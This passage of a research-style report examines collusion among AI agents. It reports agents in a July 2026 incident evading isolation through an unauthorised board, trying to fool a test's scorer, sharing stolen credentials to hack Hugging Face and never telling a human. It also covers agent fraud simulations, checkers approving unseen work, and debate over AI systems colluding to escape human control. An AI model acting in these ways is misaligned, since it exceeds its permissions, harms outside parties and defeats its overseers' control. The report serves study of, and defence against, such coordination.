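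Pricing agents have less need to talk because a seller can see its rival's price and learn from its own sales. The agents checking each other's work could learn what their partner had done only from its messages. This suggests that closing a message channel will reduce collusion more when agents have no other way to get the information they need.

There is less evidence that language speeds up collusion. Chat raised prices only slightly in Agrawal and colleagues' double auction and mostly lowered them in Neves and Bussmann's market. Fish and colleagues showed that words in an agent's own notes can change its prices, but they did not compare their sellers with sellers who could talk. Collusion returned faster beside an experienced partner, but that partner's actions changed along with its messages, so we can't tell whether the messages caused the faster return.

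Results from one game may not apply even to a similar one. Cahyono repeated most of his tests with five GPT-6-Luna histories in which the agents searched databases instead of checking code. The agents again kept colluding when the reward stopped without notice. But after a notice that the reward had ended, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes (4%), compared with 56% in the code tasks. He had also selected pairs that colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

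A better test would vary the reward and the channel separately in the same market, with new sellers that start at the competitive price. Cahyono couldn't do this in his market pilots because the new sellers did not start at that price.

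## What have large groups of agents done when they could write to each other?

Large groups of agents have used messages to share answers, divide up work and cheat on tests that each agent should have taken alone. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, about 700 agents also attacked an outside company. Nobody designed these cases as experiments on communication, so they are better evidence of what agents can do with messages than of how much messaging changed what they did.

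### How the July message board began

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI was running on its own models. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets.

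Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

An agent started the main board after concluding that its own task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software, and left a note there asking for ideas. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the note, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

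Agents had used such a board before. According to OpenAI's technical report, the practice began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI wiped the earlier board in early July while repairing the service, but its agents had built a new one by 8 July. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping the agents' memories ended collusion when the reward had also stopped. After OpenAI's wipe, by contrast, agents still faced impossible tasks and shared a service they could write to.

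Nobody told the agents to set up a board in July, but their training probably also made them more likely to do so. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes that some agents generalised from this to improvised channels. The model behind most of the July activity had been trained while the earlier board existed. During one of the training runs that contributed to that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

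### How the agents divided the work

The agents mostly shared information. METR classified about 37,400 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,300 as questions or requests, and only 3,800 as coordination. Some agents shared ways to get around the restrictions on them.

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, which became one of the main organisers. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to this organiser.

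The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, ask others to wait by posting HOLD, or block a plan by posting VETO. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what the group had done before and announced a countdown. When no one vetoed the plan, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

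In other cases the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as permission. Another complained on the board that a peer had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. After an agent posted under another's name by mistake, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. But METR found a case where the recipient of a signed message acted on it without checking the signature.

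Some agents took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Several projects needed such volunteers, and the organiser appointed recruiters to find agents that were running out of budget. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment, another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer mentioned continuity and fairness in its reasoning and apparently went ahead.

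METR sees a good deal of altruism in this, and noticed no agents living off the work of others without contributing. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already been disqualified for seeing the answer to their task. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one reasoned before agreeing. In the public goods games, by contrast, every token an agent contributed had a known cost.

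### What the group achieved

Working together let the agents do things none could have done alone. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scoring works. But it could leave behind a program that reported this to the board, where agents still running could read it. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

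The effort was nevertheless pointless. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

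Agents helped spread this mistake by warning newcomers on the board that a correct flag was not enough. The newcomers then joined the search for a way around a check that didn't exist. This wasn't deception, because both groups wanted the same thing and were wrong about the check. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used the same internal model, so they may also have been prone to the same misreading, which would make their agreement poor evidence that the claim was true.

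Whether all this was collusion again depends on the definition. The agents coordinated against the purpose of the test, which fits the definition that Nakamura and colleagues use for teams. Their behavior does not fit Foxabbott and colleagues' definition because, according to OpenAI, the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. By the time the attack ended on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories,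 according to OpenAI's technical report.

METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
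| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on stealing answers and names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also says that concern about the scorer kept many agents going after they had the correct flag. The labels support METR's reading, but not decisively. Understanding the scorer was labeled the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, but METR says the two were often hard to tell apart.

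METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The labelling agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Their labels could therefore make those agents' motives look more reasonable, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

Few agents said they joined because they were assigned to or out of loyalty to the group. If the labels are roughly right, agents joined the attack mainly because they learned from the board that there was a way in, and less because of orders or appeals to solidarity.

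Still, messages from other agents sometimes led an agent to do what it had reasoned against. OpenAI describes one that considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Rose and colleagues' causal test would suit this case, but nobody has reported rerunning the episode without the "GO" message.

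### Refusals and warnings

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. We shouldn't expect the same rate from agents in general, because most of these were already trying to cheat on their tasks. Some may also have taken part only briefly. Still, agents rarely refused once their peers were involved, even though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on.

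Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and decided to stay out. Agents also used the board to object to particular tactics. One asked whether it could email the owner of a private data set through a hacked account. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering and the first obeyed, though both were still working with a group that was breaking into other people's systems.

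None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the group were the proper authority.

Agents also used the board to post practical warnings. After one volunteer tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others told everyone not to repeat it. In Google DeepMind's September 2026 study of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures, an exploit and the warnings against it spread through the same open channels. Anthropic's August 2026 study gave agents conflicting instructions and recorded both sabotage and truces. An open channel can evidently help agents that object as well as those that cheat. In the July incident, the objections stopped individual actions but did not stop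 the attack.

### Was it the agents or the situation?

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that a developer should not rely on knowing what its agents are like, because some agents in the incident reasoned carefully, cited their instructions and joined the attack anyway. It instead examines how to structure the situation so that the feared outcome is not an equilibrium. The July figures give this view some support. Getting a correct flag took no effort once one agent had shared the method, and when most agents on the board are already attacking, one agent's refusal changes little.

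But the choice of model seems to matter too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated parts of the incident with other models. An agent got an impossible hacking task and could find a board with notes from other agents. GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents only 2% of the time, even after seeing obvious signs of them. In the same situation, the newer GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time, and then often shared what it had found.

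*OpenAI-HuggingFace* predicts that agents will take more interest in each other as multi-agent training becomes common, and that unwanted collusion will increase as a result. OpenAI's account of its own training gives some support for this, but it covers only two versions of one model, which is too few to establish a trend.

### The German wiki

Another group of agents spent weeks writing to each other on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki about programming that visitors can edit. The wiki had seen only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026. They found roughly 18,000 posts, signed with 3,700 different names the agents had chosen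 for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

The agents first managed to write on the wiki on 24 May, according to tbreak's chronology. Activity rose sharply in June, when they began to address one another and pool their answers. They also left instructions for later agents, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, which describes the wiki as a focal point. The first posts probably made it a focal point, since an almost abandoned German wiki is not an obvious place to meet. The July board grew in much the same way, from a single note that other agents found.

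The researchers worked outside OpenAI and inferred several of their conclusions. They attribute the agents to OpenAI partly because many posts were signed as coming from OpenAI agents. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits also came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. However, many other companies use Azure too, and anyone can sign a post with any name. Still, OpenAI has not treated the attribution as a mistake. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

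The agents' task is less clear. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes it as some kind of web research test with controlled internet access. Ars Technica says it was probably a test of hacking ability. No one outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part, because one agent could use several names. For the July board, METR could usually match a name to a single agent because it had the transcripts.

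Volunteers soon reported similar activity elsewhere. By one count, the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*), and the search was still turning up new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Many investigators searched other sites for strings of text from the German wiki, according to Reuters. A match is good evidence that two sets of posts are connected, but it doesn't identify the company behind them. OpenAI said its own wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident.

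### What the cases add to the experiments

These groups were far larger than those in the laboratory, where the market experiments with chat had at most five sellers and most of the experiments on shared work used pairs or small teams. They also faced problems that hardly arise between two agents, such as duplicated work, impersonation and disputes over who was in charge.

The agents also made their own channels. OpenAI gave them none for these tasks, so they can't have taken a channel as a hint to collude, as agents may have in the pricing experiments. But OpenAI gave them a test that many could not pass honestly, and it switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The same models might behave quite differently in ordinary use.

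The cases can't show how the agents would have behaved without messages. Comparing the 1,200 agents on the July board with the tens of thousands that never found it wouldn't show this either. Agents were more likely to find the board if they had an impossible task or a large budget for reasoning, and either could have led them to cheat without any help. OpenAI's records include an agent that tried to break out of its restrictions in early May, before the first known message between agents.

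The board fairly clearly enabled some actions. Hundreds of agents used credentials and discoveries they had read about there, and most would probably not have found these themselves in the same few days. It is harder to say whether the board made agents more willing to do harm or only more able to. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same impossible tasks and the same technical information, but letting only some of them read what their peers were planning. Outsiders can't run this test on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.

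## Could coordination between AI agents cause harm on a catastrophic scale?

Coordination between AI agents could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning harm that a whole country or more would struggle to recover from, but nothing observed so far comes close. People could direct many agents in fraud or political manipulation. Agents in markets or infrastructure could cause a breakdown that nobody chose. AI systems meant to check each other could all let the same danger through. Highly capable systems could also act together against human interests. The evidence for these four routes differs a good deal:

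| Route | Observed | Simulated | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and manipulation | AI-made fakes in election campaigns | Agents defrauding other agents | Groups of agents swinging elections |
| Breakdowns nobody chose | A market crash involving simpler programs | Sellers keeping prices high without talking | Agents bringing down markets or power grids |
| Checkers that agree | No clear case | Pairs approving work they couldn't inspect | A dangerous system passing every check |
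| Systems acting against people | Hundreds of agents attacking a company | Coalitions told to damage a hospital system | Systems taking control from people |

### Fraud by groups of agents

In fraud, a criminal supplies the goal, so agents don't need to develop harmful goals of their own. The fraud works only if the agents follow the criminal's instructions and the victims believe the agents. Coordination matters only if the agents achieve more as a group than they would separately.

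In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated social network with ten malicious agents and 100 ordinary users. Everyone could post, comment and send private messages. The researchers told the malicious agents to deceive as many users as possible into transferring money, but let them choose their methods and decide whether to cooperate. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, also played each of the ordinary users, who had invented ages and personalities.

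Most models did as they were told. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but the most cautious of the others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3% of the time. Their success varied much more:

| Model running the fraud | Private conversations that ended in payment | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 76.5% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
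| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 44.4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 2% |

(The last row is puzzling, since the payments were supposed to happen in private conversations.)

Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive in private, but DeepSeek-R1 defrauded more than twice as many users because it reached more of them. Its agents wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o's, and this activity kept their posts near the top of other users' feeds.

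To measure the effect of coordination, Ren and colleagues reran the DeepSeek-R1 simulation but stopped the malicious agents from sharing information and plans in private. The share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the share of private conversations that ended in payment fell from 60.2% to 35%. This is stronger evidence than the pricing experiments that a message channel increases harm, because the agents had the same goal in both conditions and clearly did more harm to others when they had the channel.

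But the size of the effect is uncertain. The tables give no margins of error, and DeepSeek-V3's result appears as 11%, 12% and 15% in what seems to be the same setup. A gap of 24 percentage points is much larger than that variation, but it comes from the model that coordinated best. The other models more often repeated steps, drifted from the task or failed to notice when to stop, so a private channel might help them less.

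The damage fraudsters did grew roughly in proportion to their number. With DeepSeek-V3, 100 malicious agents defrauded 16.5% of 1,000 users, or 1.65 victims per fraudster, while ten defrauded 18% of 100 users, or 1.8 per fraudster. When ten fraudsters faced 200 users instead of 100, the share of users defrauded fell from 12% to 7.5%, but the number of victims rose from 12 to 15. The scale of such fraud would therefore depend mainly on how many agents a criminal can afford to run. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies.

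It is much less clear how many real people would pay. DeepSeek-V3's agents defrauded 11% of simulated users running on Qwen2.5-32B but only 1% of those running on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1's success rate in private chats rose from 10.8% with a limit of five rounds to 60.2% with a limit of 40, and many people would stop replying long before the 40th round. Even widespread fraud consists of many separate losses. It would become a catastrophe only if it ruined a large part of a population at once or destroyed trust in the payment system, and the simulation tested neither.

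### Political manipulation

A similar group of agents could spread a political message instead of asking for money. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

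The danger they stress most is a false consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it, which makes sense only if the others made up their minds independently. Suppose a stranger is twice as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. Ten independent endorsements should then multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would post the endorsements whether or not the claim is true, they shouldn't change the odds. A reader who mistakes the accounts for ten independent people will be far too confident in the claim.

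Schroeder and colleagues describe how this might lead to a political crisis. Agents could spread doubts about courts or election officials in many communities at once, until voters accept a postponed election or the rejection of a valid result. They could also harass critics with abuse tailored to each person, and those critics might withdraw from public life before anyone established that the attackers were fake.

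There is evidence for the early steps. Language models have changed people's deeply held beliefs in the laboratory, and AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that have few human readers, apparently so that AI developers would collect them as training data. None of these cases shows a swarm with all five properties changing an election.

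The weakest step in the argument is the claim that posts change votes. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of a campaign run by people, which AI could overcome, and they note that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust. But the result could also mean that strangers' posts rarely change how people vote, in which case cheaper and better posts might not change many votes either. Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messages and whether people turn to smaller communities or verified news.

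The agents don't need to talk to each other for this, since an operator could direct thousands of accounts from one program. But if they divide the work and adjust the message among themselves, the operation may be harder to investigate, because there may be no central order to trace.

### Breakdowns that nobody chose

Agents can also cause harm together even when each does a reasonable job for its owner. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors tolerable in one system can compound in a network, and that a small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change the group's behavior. They note that groups of advanced agents, though still rare in early 2025, were already trading valuable assets and advising military commanders. They expect such groups to be used more in energy, transport and other infrastructure.

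A simple calculation shows how a small change can matter. Suppose the price of a share falls by 1%, and agents that limit their owners' losses respond by selling. Their sales push the price down by a further *g*%, which triggers more sales, each wave being *g* times the size of the one before. If *g* is below 1, the total fall in percent is approximately

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

The total fall is 2% when *g* is 0.5, 5% when it is 0.8 and 10% when it is 0.9, so a slight increase in the agents' sensitivity can double the damage. When *g* is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it. *g* depends on all the agents in the market, so an owner who tests one agent alone would see only a sensible rule for limiting losses.

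This pattern has occurred in markets without language models. Hammond and colleagues cite research on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour while trading programs reacted to one another's orders. The quick recovery shows that such an event need not be catastrophic. A financial system or power grid would suffer lasting damage only if agents controlled a large part of it, could act faster than people could intervene, and faced no automatic limits.

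Language models might make a breakdown more likely in two ways. If many agents run on the same model, they may respond alike to news, which raises *g*. Agents can also pass a mistake to each other in words, as in July 2026, when agents on the message board warned newcomers about a check that did not exist. But agents that can talk might also notice the problem and agree to stop. We can't tell from the experiments so far which effect is stronger, because their markets are too small and simple to crash the way a real one could.

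Making each agent loyal to its owner would not remove the danger. Hammond and colleagues note that such agents can still conflict if their owners want different things. In the example above, the selling continues even though every agent does what its owner asked.

### Checkers that fail together

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, because people can't read everything that agents write. A disaster could follow if all the checkers approved something dangerous and nobody else looked at it. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of proposals for safer AI depend on several systems in this way, and they list collusion among the risks to these proposals.

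This can happen even if the checkers don't collude. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, perhaps because developers trained them on similar data. All three then miss about 5% of faults, 50 times as many. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%. Letting the checkers discuss a case before deciding may help if one explains a fault the others overlooked, but it may hurt if one that is confidently wrong persuades the rest.

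Deliberate agreement is also possible, but the pairs that approved work they couldn't inspect were mostly responding to the reward and the message limit. They nearly always rejected faulty work once they could see the complete logs. There is no good evidence yet that current checkers protect each other's dangerous mistakes when they can see those mistakes and have no incentive to approve them.

### Could advanced systems unite against people?

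The most serious possibility is that AI systems more capable than people work together to escape human control. To do so, they would need goals that conflict with human interests, more to gain from helping each other than from helping people, some way to trust each other, and enough power to succeed before anyone stopped them.

Eric Drexler (2025) argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, as he did in 2022, that developers can avoid this by not relying on a single all-purpose system. Under his proposal, some AI systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry out its parts, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people. Each system might be untrustworthy, but one that tried to deceive people would need help from many others with different jobs and knowledge.

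He claims only that developers can create practical conditions that make collusion very hard, not that AI systems will never collude. Developers already have good reasons to want several competing answers, critics with different training, and systems that send each other only the information they need.

A simple calculation shows why he emphasises both the number of checkers and their diversity. If 20 checkers each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that none does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If they are copies that all make the same decision, that chance is 80%, however many copies there are.

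In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, argued that developers can't reliably play AI systems against each other once those systems can reason about each other's code. If 20 superintelligent systems with different goals can all do better by cooperating with each other than by serving people, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, even if developers close their message channels.

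In his example, one system designs a machine and another checks the design. Each has goals its developers didn't intend, and the two systems' goals are unrelated. The designer could commit to share what it gains with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can confirm this commitment by analysing how the designer works, it has a reason to approve. People could not join the deal, because they can't verify what the systems will do.

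The Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier shows how this could work. Suppose each system cooperates only if it predicts that the other will, and its predictions are right with probability *q*. A system that cooperates gets 3 if the other predicts this correctly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*q*. A system that defects gets 1 if the other predicts this correctly and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is therefore better when

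3*q* ≥ 5 − 4*q*, that is, *q* ≥ 5/7.

The systems need to predict each other correctly only about 71% of the time to cooperate, even though they meet once and exchange no messages. But the calculation assumes that each system treats its own choice as linked to what the other predicts. A system that treats the other's choice as already fixed would still defect.

Even if AI systems had different goals and each wanted all the world's resources for itself, they could still gain from a deal, so their rivalry is a weak objection to Yudkowsky. If people would otherwise switch both systems off, each does better by helping to remove people and then taking an even chance of winning control. Only exactly opposite goals would rule out such deals, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers could train goals that precisely. A stronger objection is that, by the same logic, one of the systems might do better by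 exposing its rival and siding with people, provided that people can make it a credible offer.

### What current agents do

Current agents show little of the ability that Yudkowsky describes. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Agents often fail even at simpler tasks, such as working out how a partner treats its promises or checking the signature on a message before acting on it.

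AI agents come closest to coordinating without conversation when they are similar. For example, two Claude Opus 4.6 agents separately decided to approve each other's unseen work. Copies of a model can match each other's choices without analysing any code. This ability is much weaker than striking a deal with an unfamiliar system, but it already undermines plans that treat copies as independent checkers.

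Drexler lists conditions that should help collusion and opposite ones that should disrupt it. Experiments with current agents bear on most of them:

| Should help collusion | Should disrupt it | What agents have done |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Without chat, pairs of sellers came to collude, while groups of five did not within 1,000 rounds |
| Some can collude without the rest | One defector can spoil it | Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals blocked nearly all the hint-sharing alliances GPT-4.1 tried to form |
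| Similar systems | Diverse systems | Models of one family matched each other more often, but mixed pairs still colluded in 69 of 90 runs when rewarded |
| Free communication | Restricted communication | Experienced colluders accepted 4 of 60 pieces of work with the channel closed, and 50 of 60 when they could read summaries |
| Repeated, visible decisions | Single decisions | Colluders stopped when they lost both their memories and the reward |
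| Shared knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge | No clear test |

These results mostly support Drexler, though the mixed pairs suggest that using different models is not enough to prevent collusion when a reward favors it. The results come from separate experiments, none of which combined all his conditions or involved systems close to the superintelligent ones he has in mind.

In the July incident, large numbers alone gave no protection against collusion. A very large group of agents coordinated, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found none that told a human. If each agent had independently had even a 0.5% chance of reporting the others, they would all have stayed silent only about one time in 700. But the incident is weaker evidence against Drexler than it may seem, because the group had nearly every other feature that he expects to help collusion. Nearly all the attackers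 ran on the same model, they could write to each other freely, and none had the job of finding fault with the rest.

The incident also shows how far current agents are from the full scenario. The attackers were trying to get past a test, and the records contain no evidence that they wanted to take control from people. This is only partly reassuring, because systems with such a narrow aim could still cause great harm if they were more capable or controlled something more important.

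Current agents' failures to coordinate can't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky's argument is about much more capable systems. He has accepted that weaker ones might not cooperate, but he doubts that anyone could do enough with them to prevent a disaster once stronger ones arrive. Drexler thinks people could do a great deal with weaker systems. He wants competing systems to search for ways of attacking and defending society, so that people can build strong defences in advance. The disagreement is therefore also about how useful AI can become before it can coordinate in the way Yudkowsky fears.

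Developers may not build the kind of systems Drexler describes, even if he is right that they can. Running copies of one model is cheaper than maintaining many different ones, and agents that share memories and talk freely are often better at ordinary work. His own list suggests that these choices also make collusion easier.

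## What prevents harmful coordination without losing the useful kind?

Researchers have tried to prevent collusion by changing agents' instructions, their payoffs, the mix of participants, the models' training and the message channels. Penalties have worked better than written bans, and training has nearly ended one form of rule-breaking without making agents noticeably worse at their tasks. But the market remedies were tested mostly in simulations where sellers couldn't talk, so those tests don't show what would break up a cartel formed through conversation.

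### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* compared a written ban on collusion with automatic penalties in Lin and colleagues' market, where two firms decide how much to make of two goods and can't message each other. In one condition, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a simple program checked each round's output for signs of a divided market, such as each firm specialising in one good. The program first warned a firm, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Each condition had 90 runs.

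| Condition | Average collusion level (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rule | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban made almost no difference to the collusion level on average. With the ban, the level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast pairs but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini pairs. Enforcement lowered the level in all six combinations of models.

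A fine deters a firm if the fine times the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm that colludes by dividing up the goods earns about 1,800 a round, 356 more than by competing. A fine of 35% of those earnings costs the firm 630, so it deters collusion only if the chance of paying it is at least 57%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough. A ban without a penalty doesn't change this calculation.

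The firms seem to have learned from being fined rather than from reading the rules. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. But it penalised the same patterns that determine the collusion level, so firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that came from the fines, so the fall doesn't measure how much buyers gained. Firms in the enforced condition also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover, which may explain some of the improvement.

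Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the same ranking in the pricing market of Fish and colleagues. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers were given the prompt that warns against undermining profitability. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 when the prompt said the market was monitored, and 0.08 when a penalty reduced their profits. The penalty grew with how far and how long a seller had charged more than the competitive price, and the sellers saw only the lower profits. Each condition had only seven runs, so these figures are rough.

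In Cahyono's experiments, by contrast, an unexplained penalty did little until the agents received a message naming the violation. His agents were already colluding when the penalty began, whereas Garra's sellers faced theirs from the start. A seller can also lower its price slightly and see whether profits improve. The main practical problem with Garra's penalty is that the regulator has to know the competitive price. Garra calculated this price from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it.

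### Paying agents to report each other

None of the agents in the July incident told a human about the attack. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying agents for such reports. Each agent leaves a deposit when it joins a system. The first colluder to report the others before they do any damage receives their deposits, and encryption hides who reported. The reporter must put up a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false.

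Suppose *n* agents collude, each expects to gain *G*, and each has left a deposit *D*. An agent that reports the others collects their deposits, worth (*n* − 1)*D*, so reporting pays better than colluding when *D* is above *G*/(*n* − 1). If three colluders each expect to gain 3,000, a deposit of just over 1,500 is enough. For the same *G*, a larger group needs a smaller deposit from each agent because the one that reports collects more of them.

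Liu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in a system that paid 100 per task. Without a deposit, all three colluded every time. With the least random output setting, Gemini stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek stopped at 2,000. More random settings required larger deposits, up to 3,000 or 4,000.

The reward and the anonymity both helped reduce collusion. Without a reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. At a deposit of 1,000, its rate was 85% without anonymity and 63% with it.

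These results come from models choosing whether to collude after learning the payoffs. In the simulations of the whole system, Liu and colleagues decided in advance which agents would collude and which would report, so those simulations don't show how often agents would report. The scheme also depends on someone checking each report by watching whether the accused agents behave as described. Their proof can also require a larger deposit than the 2,000 they recommend. If two colluders could take over all 1,000 tasks in the simulation, the deposit would have to equal the profit on 500 tasks.

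The scheme might also discourage useful teamwork. If the line between collusion and ordinary coordination is unclear, an agent may avoid making plans with a partner that could profit by reporting it. The experiments didn't measure this.

### More sellers, or different ones

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varied the number of sellers, all using the same DeepSeek model, in a market where they could see each other's prices but not talk. The paper compares every group's prices with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table instead uses the competitive price for each group size, calculated from the paper's demand formula.

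| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Adding a third seller made things worse for buyers. The three sellers charged $2.00 on average, exactly what a single owner of all three products would charge. Prices fell with four and five sellers. The paper concludes that five sellers failed to sustain collusion, because their prices never stayed close together for long and ended only 3% above the two-seller benchmark. But the 3% is based on the lowest price in the final round, and even that price was about 15% above the competitive price for five sellers.

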